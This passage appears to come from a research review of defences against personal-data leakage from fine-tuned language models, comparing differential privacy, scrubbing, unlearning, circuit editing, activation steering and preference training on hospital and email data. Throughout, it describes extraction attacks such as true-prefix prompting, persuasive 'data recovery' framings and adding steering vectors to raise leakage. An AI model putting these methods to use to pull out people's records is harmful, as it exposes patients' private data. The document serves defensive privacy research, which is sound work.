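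$B$ is the batch size and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. A record with a rare name tends to produce a large gradient because the model predicted it badly. Clipping limits how much that gradient can change the weights, and the noise hides much of the remaining effect. The model still learns patterns that many records share, because their gradients add up.

For the same reason, the protection weakens when many records contain the same fact. If $k$ records mention Marta Lindqvist, the multiplier grows from $e^{\varepsilon}$ to $e^{k\varepsilon}$, which is about 8.9 million for two letters at $\varepsilon = 8$. Lukas and colleagues give the example of a woman's cancer diagnosis that circulates among a few people. Differential privacy can hide whether any one of them contributed a message, but the model may still learn the diagnosis from the messages together. A deployer could treat everything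 about one patient as a single record, but would first have to find every document that mentions the patient. Lukas and colleagues note that the size of such groups is often unknown, and that assuming the worst case badly damages the model.

Experiments from 2023 used versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model, fine-tuned on court cases, company emails and reviews of healthcare facilities. Differential privacy reduced leakage substantially but left about 3 percent of the personal data extractable. On the court cases, scrubbing and differential privacy at $\varepsilon = 8$ raised perplexity by similar amounts.

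Hughes, Duddu and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *PATCH* on the same type of court data with some newer models. They sampled 10,000 texts from each model, starting from an empty prompt, and measured the share of the names, locations and nationalities in the training data that appeared in those texts. They excluded anything the model had also produced before fine-tuning.

| Model | Leaked, no defence | Leaked, ε = 8 | Leaked, ε = 1 | Perplexity, no defence | Perplexity, ε = 8 | Perplexity, ε = 1 |
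|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 6.97% | 6.12% | 3.04% | 8.72 | 14.91 | 16.40 |
| GPT-2 Large | 10.92% | 5.38% | 1.97% | 9.14 | 12.00 | 14.97 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4.26% | 0.57% | 0.39% | 13.48 | 20.63 | 24.84 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.86% | 0.53% | 0.10% | 8.13 | 15.66 | 42.01 |

At $\varepsilon = 8$, leakage fell by more than 80 percent in the two newer models but hardly at all in GPT-2 Medium, where the difference is within the variation between runs. Perplexity almost doubled in Llama-3.2-1B, and at $\varepsilon = 1$ it was five times the original figure, but in Qwen3-1.7B it rose only from 11.89 to 12.15 at $\varepsilon = 8$.

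The training settings may explain part of the loss in model quality. DP-SGD adds noise once per batch, so a larger batch dilutes it. Hughes and colleagues report a batch size of 8 for fine-tuning, which is very small for this method. A deployer with more computing power could probably get a better model for the same $\varepsilon$. Li and colleagues put the time per record at only 1.2 times that of ordinary training, and they considered the method promising when combined with fine-tuning that adjusts just a small part of the model.

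### A secret that is not an identifier

*Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, published in October 2026 by researchers at Johns Hopkins University and OpenAI, compares several of these defences on the same data. The researchers generated 5,000 artificial patient records and added 100 more, each containing an invented drug name such as "Mabsartinib". These extra records appeared 1, 4, 16, 32 or 64 times. The researchers then fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3.5-4B-Base and gpt-oss-20b, and gave them the text of each extra record up to the drug name.

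They ranked the true drug name against 6,300 invented alternatives by the probability the model gave each. The table shows how often the true name came first.

| Defence | Qwen3.5-4B-Base | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning, no defence | 86% | 73% |
| Scrubbing | 87% | 68% |
| Goldfish loss | 53% | 37% |
| Rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 12% | 4% |
| Privacy-aware rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 5% | 1% |
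| DP-SGD, ε = 8 | 0% | 0% |

Scrubbing made little difference, since the software is designed to find names and addresses, not drugs. It lowered the chance that Qwen3.5-4B-Base would produce a drug name from 16 to 7 percent when the name had appeared once in the training data, and from 99 to 94 percent when it had appeared 64 times. The test deliberately used a secret that the scrubber isn't designed to remove, so it is weak evidence of how well scrubbing protects names. But an unusual drug or diagnosis can identify a patient to someone who knows them. In the example record, the scrubber also left in the patient's date of birth, age, sex and ethnicity.

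Differential privacy kept the probability of the drug names below one in 100 billion in both models, about the level before fine-tuning, even when a record appeared 64 times. This is far better than the formal guarantee requires, because for 64 copies at $\varepsilon = 8$ the guarantee has a multiplier of $e^{512}$, which is too large to be a useful limit. The models trained with differential privacy were worse at predicting new medical records than most of the others. The researchers ran each setting with a single random seed, so small differences in the table may not be reliable.

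Goldfish loss leaves about a quarter of tokens out of the training loss, using a fixed rule so that the same tokens are omitted from every copy of a text. Repeating the text therefore doesn't train the model further on those tokens. The chance that Qwen3.5-4B-Base produced a drug name levelled off at 30 to 40 percent, which is still far too high for a medical secret.

In rewriting, another language model produces a new version of each record. A plain instruction asked for a paraphrase that preserved every medical fact, while a privacy-aware instruction asked the model to replace any rare or distinctive detail with a plausible fictional one. When GPT-5.5 followed the privacy-aware instruction, the fine-tuned model was no more likely to produce most of the drug names than it was before fine-tuning, and it predicted new records about as well as a model trained on the originals. The failures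 were concentrated in a few records. Among the drugs that appeared 16 times, Qwen3.5-4B-Base had a 0.5 percent chance of producing the most likely one and a one in 100 billion chance of producing the next. Average leakage can therefore be low even when the rewriter has left in one patient's secret.

Here too, a model follows a privacy instruction, but before training instead of at deployment. The rewriter can see the record and faces no attacker, but its mistakes still reach the weights, and the method offers no formal guarantee. The results also depend on the rewriter. When the small open model Qwen3.5-4B did the privacy-aware rewriting, Qwen3.5-4B-Base still ranked the true drug first for 24 percent of the records. To get the better result, a hospital would have to send its records to an outside company.

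Rewriting can also make the medical details wrong. In one example, GPT-5.5 changed a 29-year-old patient to a 42-year-old and a heart bypass to a different procedure. Qwen3.5-4B turned a normal pregnancy into an ectopic one. The comparison measured usefulness by how well the fine-tuned models predicted new records, which may not show whether they had learned false links between age, illness and treatment.

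### Combining two fine-tuned models

In *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility*, Segal, Elovici and Shabtai (2026) seek a privacy guarantee that reduces utility less than differential privacy does. They split the private dataset in two, fine-tune one model on each half, and combine the two models' predictions to generate each token. If Marta Lindqvist's record is in only one half, the model trained on the other half can't have memorised her name from it. A combined model whose predictions stay close to those of both models should be unlikely to reveal her name.

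The simplest way to combine the two models is to take the lower probability for each token and rescale the results to sum to 1. Segal and colleagues show why this can fail. Suppose there are ten possible tokens. The first model has memorised one of them and gives it a probability of 0.91, with 0.01 for each of the others. The second model gives every token 0.1. The lower values are 0.1 for the memorised token and 0.01 for each of the other nine, for a total of 0.19. After rescaling, the memorised token has a probability of 0.53, about five times what the second model gave it.

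Their method, SCP-$\Delta_r$, first divides each probability by the geometric mean of that model's probabilities. In the example, the memorised token scores 58 in the first model and 1 in the second, while every other token scores 0.64 and 1. Taking the lower of each token's two scores and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the memorised token a probability of 0.15. At each step, the method also keeps the new scores of only the ten tokens whose changes matter most in each model and resets the others to match the model before fine-tuning.

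For a prompt $x$ and a token $y$, the combined model $r$ then satisfies

$$\frac{r(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} \le \frac{t_r(x)}{t_q(x)} \cdot e^{k_x}$$

where $q$ is the model that did not train on the record, $t$ is the geometric mean of a model's token probabilities, and $k_x$ measures how far apart the two models' scores are. For 99 percent of the prompts that Segal and colleagues tested, $k_x$ was at most 0.004, which allows an increase of 0.4 percent apart from the factor $t_r/t_q$. They expect that factor to be small for most prompts. The bound applies to every prompt, so an attacker cannot escape it by rewording a request.

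The method was tested on Llama 2 7B, trained on invented names paired with ten-digit ID numbers for 50 epochs to encourage memorisation. A single fine-tuned model revealed 73 percent of the full numbers. The simple combination revealed 15 percent, and SCP-$\Delta_r$ revealed less than 0.1 percent. On paper abstracts, stories and code, the combined model predicted the next token of new text at least as accurately as the single model (50 against 47 percent on the abstracts). However, the combined model drew on twice as much training data, which could hide a small loss in accuracy. A little memorisation remained. Given the start of a training abstract, the combined model predicted the next token correctly 46 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for a single model on abstracts it had never seen.

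The guarantee holds only if each secret appears in just one half of the data. A hospital would have to put all of a patient's letters in the same half, along with any relative's letter that mentions the patient. It would also have to run three models for every answer. The protection applies only when the models are combined, so anyone who obtains one of the fine-tuned models has the model that revealed 73 percent of the ID numbers.

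### Unlearning

Unlearning is for personal data that is already in the weights, for example when a patient asks for deletion after the hospital has fine-tuned its model. Retraining from the start without that patient's records is expensive, so unlearning methods adjust the existing weights instead. Many of them minimise a sum such as

$$L_{\text{forget}}(D_f) + \lambda L(D_r)$$

where $D_f$ is the data to forget, $D_r$ is data whose effects the model should keep, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The methods differ mainly in the first term.

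Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the ordinary training loss, so each step makes the private text less likely. The reversed loss has no natural stopping point. Too many steps can damage the model's general language ability and push the probability of "Marta Lindqvist" far below the 0.000003 that a model not trained on the name would give it. Someone who could compare the model before and after unlearning might then identify her because the probability of her name had fallen so far.

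Another group of methods trains the model to give a replacement, such as a refusal, an invented name or a placeholder. Mitsubishi Electric retrained its model this way for the LLM Privacy Challenge, and the retraining alone prevented only 24 percent of the leaks. A third group trains the model to imitate a reference. The version in *LLM-PBE* uses a second model trained on the deleted records, and adjusts the original until the gap between the two resembles the usual gap between how a model handles data it has seen and data it has not. UnDial, which Szep and colleagues compared with differential privacy and preference training, trains the model to imitate its own predictions with the memorised tokens made less likely.

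A low probability after the original prefix does not prove that the data is gone. The model may have learned to avoid the name only after that prefix, and an attacker who controls the prompt can try others. A proper test would therefore use questions and prefixes not used in the unlearning, and compare the answers with those of a model that never trained on the record.

Further training is a harsher test. It can bring back supposedly forgotten information, as in the studies that *Prune the Leaky Neurons* cites. This is probably because unlearning usually changes the weights as little as possible to protect the model's other abilities, and a small change may be easy to reverse. But the ReGap attack gained almost nothing after unlearning aimed at its target addresses, so recovery is not inevitable.

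Compressing a model could reverse unlearning even without an attacker. Many deployers store each weight with fewer digits to save memory. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.47 and compression rounds to the nearest quarter, both values become 0.5 and the change is lost. A deployer who has unlearned a patient's data should therefore test the compressed model that will run, as well as the full version.

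Unlearning that only suppresses the data may be enough against an attacker limited to a chat window, who cannot retrain or compress the model. It is much less reassuring if the deployer publishes the model's weights.

### Editing the parts that carry personal data

Hughes and colleagues' own method, PATCH, tries to find and disable the pathways in a model that personal data depends on. They start with pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "Mr. John Smith vs. The State" and the same sentence with "Heidi" in place of "John". They compare the model's internal activity on the two versions to score the connections between its attention heads, the components that move information from one part of a text to another. They do this for names, locations and nationalities, select the connections that score in the top 1 or 5 percent for all three, and set them to zero or an average value.

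This cut the share of personal data that leaked from about 8.5 to 1.2 percent in GPT-2 Medium, while perplexity rose from roughly 9 to 10. In GPT-2 Large, leakage fell from about 11 to 1.8 percent. Both models leaked less than they did with differential privacy at $\varepsilon = 8$, and their perplexity rose less. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the overall reduction, with 80 to 86 percent in its results and "up to 65%" in its abstract.

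Adding PATCH to a model trained with differential privacy brought leakage below 1 percent. In GPT-2 Large, however, about 80 percent of the personal data the model still leaked was genuine, up from around 40 percent without any defence, so an attacker would find fewer names but could trust them more. The largest model tested had 1.7 billion parameters, and all the attacks began with an empty prompt. A true-prefix attack gives the model much more context, so these results do not establish how well PATCH would protect a patient whose redacted record the attacker already holds.

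Reducing one leak can also increase another. Hughes and colleagues cite studies by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Borkar and colleagues (2025) in which protecting some personal data made other personal data leak more. One possible reason is that disabling a whole component to protect one type of data disturbs others. In Hughes and colleagues' own analysis of the network, the pathways for different types ran through many of the same attention heads (54 to 96 percent overlap) but used mostly different connections between them (23 to 50 percent overlap). The study by Borkar and colleagues, *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training*, also covers changes to the training data. A hospital that removes one patient's records should repeat its leakage tests for the remaining patients as well as for that patient.

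A defence can also change a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights or prompt. In *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models*, Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues (2026) searched for a single vector at each layer that makes personal data more likely when added to the model's activations. They learned these vectors from text the model had generated, so they needed no access to the private dataset. Subtracting the vectors should make personal data less likely.

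The subtraction was tested on GPT-Neo, a 125-million-parameter model, after it had been fine-tuned on two email archives. For the archive of a web standards group, subtraction reduced the number of names extracted by an attack that began with an empty prompt from 4,017 to 3,090, and the number of email addresses from 716 to 677. It had a larger effect on attacks using prompts optimised to elicit personal data, reducing the names extracted from 4,399 to 1,951. On the Enron archive, subtraction stopped nearly all the leaks from these optimised prompts, but the model's output also deteriorated.

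This subtraction has an advantage over a privacy instruction because a chat user cannot turn it off. However, most of the email addresses can still be extracted, and the subtraction gives no protection once someone else runs the model. That person can even add the vectors instead of subtracting them. When Marchyok and colleagues did this to Llama 3 8B, the number of genuine Enron names they extracted with the optimised prompts rose from 38,411 to 51,810.

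## What happens when a model is trained to follow the privacy instruction?

Lyu and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning with a safety prompt present can teach a model to ignore the prompt. A deployer can instead train the model on answers that obey the privacy instruction. Szep and colleagues did this with models they had already fine-tuned on hospital letters and financial documents, so the personal data was in the weights. On the hospital letters, an attack recovered 41 percent fewer names from a 1-billion-parameter model after the extra training, and 94 percent fewer from an 8-billion-parameter one. They did not test the instruction without the extra training, so it is unknown how much the instruction contributed by itself.

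### How the preference training works

The training used direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each training example began with the same system prompt, which told the model to withhold all personal data, followed by 150 tokens from a document and two versions of the next 20 tokens. One version was the original text, which contained at least two pieces of personal data. The model learned to prefer the other version, in which all the personal data was masked.

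Xiao, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *PrivacyMind*, also used DPO to hide personal data. For one pair, their loss is equivalent to

$$L = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{R_l}{R_w}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

Here $w$ is the preferred, masked version and $l$ is the rejected original. $R_w$ is the probability of $w$ in the model being trained, divided by its probability in a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, and $R_l$ is the same ratio for $l$. The loss falls when the masked version becomes more likely than it was in the frozen copy, or when the original becomes less likely. The setting $\beta$ controls how quickly the loss falls as $R_w$ rises relative to $R_l$.

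For Marta Lindqvist's record, $w$ would contain "Patient: [NAME]" and $l$ would contain her name. At the start, the two models are identical, so the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes the masked version ten times more likely and the original a hundred times less likely. With $\beta$ at the common setting of 0.1, the loss falls to 0.41. With $\beta$ at 0.01, it falls only to 0.66, so training continues to change the model further. Szep and colleagues needed the lower $\beta$ to get enough masking. They also had to keep the learning rate low, because at 0.000005 or more the models masked too much and lost other abilities.

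Like scrubbing, DPO requires someone to find the personal data before masking it, but only in a sample of the documents. Szep and colleagues used 1,489 pairs from the financial documents and 5,636 from the hospital letters.

### Financial documents

The financial dataset contained about 31,000 invented documents in seven languages, and the models had to sort them into 52 types. Szep and colleagues compared DPO with differential privacy (DP), UnDial unlearning and a regularisation method that alternates ordinary fine-tuning steps with steps that apply UnDial's loss to personal data. The table shows how many names a true-prefix attack with greedy decoding recovered from Llama 3.2 1B.

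| Model | Names recovered | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 3,402 | 12.1% |
| Fine-tuned, no defence | 3,601 | 87.2% |
| Regularisation | 3,297 | 81.1% |
| DPO | 2,616 | 79.2% |
| UnDial | 2,717 | 76.2% |
| DP, ε = 6 | 3,563 | 74.8% |
| DP, ε = 2 | 3,304 | 66.2% |

DPO reduced the number of recovered names by 27 percent, but it also lowered accuracy by 8 percentage points. Most of the recovered names were probably guesses, because the model already completed 3,402 names before fine-tuning, and the invented documents often use stock names such as John Doe. Fine-tuning added a net 199 names, while DPO removed 985, so DPO must have suppressed many names that the model could produce without seeing the documents.

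DPO's effect also varied by type of data. It cut the number of recovered addresses from 990 to 295, but the number of recovered email addresses fell only from 2,695 to 2,586, which is still more than the 2,176 recovered before fine-tuning.

The UnDial figure is doubtful. A breakdown by data type in the same paper gives 4,031 names instead of 2,717, which would mean UnDial increased leakage. The higher number matches the total in that breakdown, and the task accuracy there also differs slightly, so the two figures may come from different training runs.

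Szep and colleagues also gave UnDial and regularisation a harder test than a hospital would. They trained each method on one set of names and attacked a different set, so the results measure whether the suppression spreads to other people's names. They do not mention separating the names this way for DPO, which may therefore have had an advantage.

### Hospital letters

The other two datasets came from a Munich university hospital. One contained 2,553 German pathology reports, from which the models had to extract tumour details. Greedy decoding recovered no names from any model trained on these reports, and Szep and colleagues did not apply DPO to those models.

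The other dataset contained 26,306 German discharge summaries, and the models had to use them to write follow-up plans. The table shows how many correct names the true-prefix attack recovered when it sampled 32 answers per prefix. The task score measures how close the plans were in meaning to the real ones, and its maximum is 1.

| Training | 1B | 3B | 8B | Task score, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 82 | 164 | 478 | 0.399 |
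| Fine-tuned, no defence | 71 | 133 | 226 | 0.739 |
| DP, ε = 6 | 91 | 85 | 264 | 0.715 |
| UnDial | 43 | 138 | 202 | 0.635 |
| DPO | 42 | 25 | 14 | 0.701 |

DPO worked better with larger models, while DP and UnDial hardly helped the largest one. Szep and colleagues think larger models make better use of the preference pairs. The 8-billion-parameter result comes from a single training run, but the difference is too large to dismiss easily.

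The 14 names are also far fewer than the 478 the same model produced before it was fine-tuned on the letters. Szep and colleagues found that the number of greedy answers matching any name in the dataset fell from 5,469 after fine-tuning to 18 after DPO. The model had almost stopped writing patients' names, whether memorised or guessed. This follows the instruction, but the names could still be in the weights.

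The task score may understate this drawback. Szep and colleagues had masked the personal data in the follow-up plans, so the test doesn't penalise a model that never writes a name. A hospital that wants complete letters could get placeholders instead of patients' names, a problem Furukawa and Oprea found with scrubbing.

Regularisation backfired on the letters. With it, the number of names the 1-billion-parameter model got right under greedy decoding rose from 1 to 2,006. Those correct answers included only 17 different names, so the model was probably repeating a few common ones.

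### Repeated training runs

Szep and colleagues repeated the experiment on the letters with different random seeds, but only for the 1-billion-parameter model. They ran DP three times and the other methods five times. In the table's second and third columns, the attack supplied the first letter of each name. The fourth column shows how many answers to the ordinary attack matched any name in the dataset.

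| Training | Correct names | Different correct names | Matches with any name | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no defence | 45.6 | 14.0 | 1,562 | 0.719 |
| DP | 27.3 | 13.0 | 327 | 0.701 |
| UnDial | 29.0 | 13.8 | 1,631 | 0.700 |
| DPO | 31.0 | 13.0 | 1,343 | 0.721 |

The paper concludes that even the best methods reduced direct leakage by only about 40 percent. That figure understates the defences, because the model already completed 25 names before fine-tuning. Removing everything the model had learned from the letters would presumably bring the count back to about 25, a reduction of 45 percent, and differential privacy came close to that.

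The undefended average is also unreliable, because one of the five runs produced 91 correct names while the others produced between 29 and 36. Without that run, the average is about 34, and the defences appear to make much less difference. The number of different names, which is closer to the number of patients at risk, hardly changed under any method.

DP had the lowest average in the fourth column and varied least between runs, with a standard deviation of 149, compared with 1,118 for DPO. Much of DPO's variation came from the fine-tuned models it started with, which had between 376 and 2,925 matches. DPO lowered the count in all five runs, though in one it fell only from 2,925 to 2,877. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same seed, DP lowered the count in two runs and raised it in the third. When the attack supplied the first letter, the number of matches with any name varied as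 much under DP as under DPO.

### Why DP and DPO did not add up

DP and DPO seemed to have complementary strengths in the 1-billion-parameter model. In the main run, DP cut the number of matches with any name from 1,604 to 161, while DPO cut the number of correct names found by repeated sampling from 71 to 42. Szep and colleagues therefore applied DPO to a model they had trained with DP.

The combined model kept the low number of matches (155) but not the protection against sampling. The attack found 107 correct names, compared with 91 for DP alone. The task score was 0.682, lower than with either method by itself.

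Szep and colleagues suggest that training with DP limits how much the model can improve under DPO. The DPO loss fell smoothly in the combined model but ended slightly higher than without DP. This does little to explain why the combination failed. DPO suppressed lucky guesses in other models, which counts against the idea that it failed here because DP had left only such guesses to remove, although 91 is close to the 82 names recovered before fine-tuning. Szep and colleagues report only one run of the combination, so the difference between 91 and 107 could be chance. Different DPO settings might also have worked better on a model trained with DP.

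### The instruction's share of the effect

Separating the effect of the instruction from the effect of the training would require attacking both the fine-tuned model and the DPO model, each with and without the system prompt. Szep and colleagues report only one result for each model. They do not say how many of the 226 names the attack would have recovered from the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model if they had added the instruction without DPO training.

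Their description of the training and evaluation also does not state whether the system prompt was present during the attacks. They describe each attack prompt as a fixed 50 tokens of document text, which suggests that the attacks used this prefix alone. If so, the DPO model withheld names without being given the instruction, and deleting the instruction would not help an attacker. If the system prompt was present, deleting it might cause the model to reveal some of the names.

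Because every preference pair contained the system prompt, the model could have learned to mask personal data in every situation or only when given that particular wording. Adding pairs without the prompt, in which the masked version is still preferred, would encourage the model to mask in every situation.

Testing the trained model without its prompt matters most to a deployer who plans to share the weights. Even if the model passes, further fine-tuning could make it reveal the names again, as sometimes happens after unlearning. Szep and colleagues did not test this.

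### Reworded requests

Szep and colleagues also put the true prefix inside three more persuasive prompts. In the first, they told the model that the text came from a confidential training corpus and asked for an exact continuation, including names. They presented the second as data recovery and wrote the third to look like a leaked confidential document. The table shows the 1-billion-parameter model's matches with any name in the discharge summaries.

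| Prompt | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| True prefix alone | 1,940 | 1,604 | 1,163 |
| Exact continuation | 44,304 | 44,138 | 43,461 |
| Data recovery | 45,637 | 46,186 | 45,124 |
| Confidential document | 5,921 | 6,527 | 6,782 |

Most of the 46,186 matches are probably due to chance, although the researchers interpret the higher counts as evidence that the plain prefix greatly underestimates memorisation. The data-recovery prompt produced almost as many matches before the model was trained on the letters as afterwards. The first two prompts encourage the model to write names, and a model that writes many German names will match some of the thousands in a hospital archive. None of these prompts produced more than two names that were correct for the record in question.

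DPO reduced the matches by 27 percent with the plain prefix but by only 2 percent with the data-recovery prompt. The preference pairs contained ordinary document text, so they did not train the model to withhold names from someone who asked for them. Adding such requests to the pairs might help. The 8-billion-parameter model might also have resisted the prompt better, but Szep and colleagues ran this test only on the smallest model.

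### An earlier approach using both versions of an answer

In a paper first released as *Large Language Models Can Be Good Privacy Protection Learners*, Xiao and colleagues included a privacy instruction in the fine-tuning data instead of adding a second stage of training. In the simplest version, they instructed the model to replace sensitive information with labels such as NAME and trained it on the masked answer. In other versions, the model learned to write both the original answer and a masked one, each under its own heading. At deployment, software shows the user only the masked answer.

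They argue for training on both the original and the masked text because the masked text can be worked out from the original and a list of what to hide, but not the other way round. A model that learns both therefore has more information than one trained only on masked text. This is an argument that the model will be more useful, not that personal data will stay out of its weights, since it trains on every private detail.

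Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on three sets of medical questions and answers. On the largest, a set of study flashcards, they report these changes in the share of output tokens that a detector labelled as personal data:

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data replaced by labels | −36.0% | −30.4% |
| DPO | −13.0% | −4.8% |
| Instruction with masked answer only | −35.6% | −31.7% |
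| Masked answer first, then original | −0.4% to −4.0% | −3.9% to −6.1% |
| Original answer first, then masked | −39.1% to −48.4% | −39.1% to −47.0% |

The order made a large difference, plausibly because a model that writes the original first can copy it and replace the names, whereas a model that starts with the masked answer has to decide what to hide as it writes. But the advantage of writing the original first disappeared on a set of invented questions and answers about personal details, where both orders reduced the share by 42 to 49 percent.

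Writing the original first also creates a security problem, because the model produces the private answer every time and only the software keeps it from the user. An attacker can read it by getting the model to put the original under the wrong heading, or by running the model without the software.

The experiment did not measure how many training records an attacker could recover. The detector labels names, organisations and addresses, and much of the source text is general medical reference material. In one example, a related defence removed the place where doctors had reported a cluster of chronic fatigue syndrome, which is not private information about a patient. The measure also divides by answer length, so a longer answer with the same number of names counts as more private.

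DPO did much worse here than in the 8-billion-parameter model of Szep and colleagues. Xiao and colleagues suggest that it needed more preference data. The two studies used such different datasets and measures that their results do not show how well DPO works in general.

### Pushing secrets below their normal probability

In *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, Yang, Liu and Li (2026) mixed privacy pairs into the preference data usually used to make a chat model helpful and harmless. In each privacy pair, the rejected answer revealed an invented identifier and the preferred answer did not. They then gave the model the start of each identifier and measured the probability of the rest.

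With the largest number of privacy pairs, the average log-probability per token of the identifiers fell from −7.3 to −31.9 in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The preference training made the identifiers far less likely than in the comparison model, which had never trained on them, so the drop did not come from undoing memorisation. As with unlearning by gradient ascent, an unusually low probability could itself reveal that a string was in the training data.

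Yang and colleagues tested the same identifiers they had used in training, so the result does not show whether the model would withhold a new one. They say the method is not a defence against extraction attacks.

### A secret key instead of an instruction

Some deployers want the model to reveal personal data to staff but not to the public. A system prompt could make this distinction, but only if the model reliably follows it. Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, train separate adapters (small sets of extra weights attached to an unchanged base model), one on the original records and another on scrubbed ones. A third option is an adapter trained with differential privacy.

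A small component checks the start of the input for a secret token. If the token is correct, the component switches on the adapter that can reveal personal data; otherwise, it switches on a protective one. It selected the correct adapter every time in the reported tests. A user without the token can't change which adapter is used by writing a persuasive request, because the component ignores the rest of the text.

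The protection is then only as good as the scrubbing or differential privacy behind the protective adapter. It also depends on keeping the adapter files from attackers, since anyone who had them could presumably load the revealing adapter without the key.

### Training for data in the conversation

Other researchers train models to protect data in their context, not in their weights.

In *PrivAct* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026), one model drafts a message, a second checks it and a third revises it. The researchers generated several versions at each stage, had another model judge the final messages, and used DPO to train the second and third models towards the versions that led to better results. Any leak made a message's score negative, and a leaking message scored even lower if it was helpful. This stopped the models from scoring higher by leaking a little to make an answer more useful.

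Across six arrangements of these models, 4.1 to 7.3 percent of messages leaked personal data after training, compared with 6.5 to 9.3 percent without a privacy measure. A privacy prompt without training increased leakage in four of the six. The trained models were also slightly more helpful. But when Cheng and colleagues generated ten messages for each scenario, at least one leaked personal data in 24 to 36 percent of scenarios. They trained and tested the models on scenarios from PrivacyLens. On a second benchmark, the trained models did better on some measures and worse on others.

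Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents*, trained a second model to write privacy instructions for the assistant and left the assistant's own weights unchanged. The second model reads each new message or document and writes instructions on what the assistant may share with the person asking. A fixed privacy instruction raised the share of sensitive items that the assistant protected from 35.5 to 48.1 percent. Instructions written for each step raised it to 75.9 percent before the second model had any special training.

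Attackers who searched for effective tactics, such as false claims of urgency or consent, reduced these figures to 11.8 percent for the fixed instruction and 38.1 percent for the tailored ones. Wen and colleagues then collected conversations in which the assistant had leaked something and cut each one off just before the leak. The second model wrote new guidance at that point, and they rewarded it based on what the assistant did next. This training raised protection under attack from 32.3 to 79.5 percent for the version they trained. In new scenarios, the assistant protected 94.2 percent of the sensitive items and shared 80.6 percent of the items it was supposed to share.

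## Which does better when prompting and training are tested side by side?

Training usually reduces leakage more than an instruction does, but the gap depends on where the data is and how researchers count leaks. Prompting did worst in the test closest to a hospital's situation, where a one-line instruction had no effect on a model that had memorised facts about invented people. An instruction did reduce the copying of memorised news articles. When the data was in the conversation, prompting came closer to training and beat it on some measures. The Mitsubishi Electric entry and the experiment by Szep and colleagues don't show which does better, because both combined a prompt with training.

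### Instructions against unlearning

*Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024) tested whether prompts and filters could match unlearning on three benchmarks used to evaluate it. The one most relevant to personal data is TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Its creators fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on the full set, so the facts are in the weights. The model must then stop answering questions about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors while still answering those about the rest.

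Thaker and colleagues put a one-line instruction to forget before each question, and the model's answers did not change. A longer or firmer instruction might have worked better. But fine-tuning had taught the model to answer these exact questions, mostly word for word, and one sentence may not be enough to override that.

They then filtered the model's output without changing the model itself. In most versions, another model checked each answer for information about anyone on a list of names. If it found any, the user got a refusal.

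| Filter | Refusals, 2 forgotten authors | Refusals, 20 forgotten authors | Other questions answered correctly, 2 forgotten | Other questions answered correctly, 20 forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.0% | 92.2% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 82.5% | 92.5% | 75.3% | 21.2% |
| Llama 2 7B with a trained classifier | 97% | 97% | 99% | 93% |
| Search for the author's name | 100% | 92% | 100% | 100% |

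With a list of 20 names, Llama 2 7B also blocked most of the harmless answers. Training a small classifier on top of it largely solved this. A plain text search did about as well as GPT-4, because nearly every question names one author. Questions about real patients would not always name them. Someone could ask about "the man who had his left hip replaced on 3 May" and learn his date of birth without his name ever appearing.

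An instruction worked better on the Harry Potter books, which Llama 2 had learned in its original training. Eldan and Russinovich had fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat to forget the books. Thaker and colleagues instead told the unmodified model to answer as if it had never known about them. They asked 300 questions and had GPT-4 rate how much familiarity with the series each answer showed, from 0 to 5. The instruction halved Llama 2 7B's score, but 20 steps of fine-tuning reduced it further. With the same instruction, Llama 2 13B scored lower than the 7B model did after 20 steps of fine-tuning, and GPT-4 scored lower still, often by refusing to answer. These results suggest that instructions work better in more capable models, though the last two comparisons are between prompting in one model and fine-tuning in another.

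The contrast between the two benchmarks resembles PrivQA's result, in which GPT-3.5 protected famous people far better than obscure ones. Harry Potter is a single well-known topic that a model can easily recognise. A patient is more like one of the invented authors, who are harder for a model to recognise.

The Harry Potter instruction also had side effects. It reduced accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 57.7 to 18.9 percent. After 120 steps of fine-tuning, accuracy was 55.7 percent. Guessing among the four options would give about 25 percent, so the instruction must have disrupted how the model answered. Accuracy hardly changed on two other tests and fell by about 10 percentage points on a third.

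The third benchmark, WMDP, has multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. An instruction to answer such questions incorrectly reduced accuracy on biology from 63.7 to 48.7 percent. An unlearning method called RMU reduced it to 31.2 percent, close to chance. The instruction also lowered the model's MMLU score from 58.1 to 46.1 percent, while RMU lowered it only to 57.1. A filter that checked each question before the model saw it reduced biology accuracy slightly more than the instruction did, to 47.5 percent, and lowered the MMLU score only to 56.6.

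### Suppression that passes for removal

A text search that leaves every weight unchanged can score almost perfectly on TOFU's questions. Thaker and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks can't be used to tell whether data has been removed or only suppressed, because they test only the model's outputs. A high score for a fine-tuned model is therefore weak evidence that the data is gone from its weights. Thaker and colleagues call for metrics that can separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of a prompt or filter.

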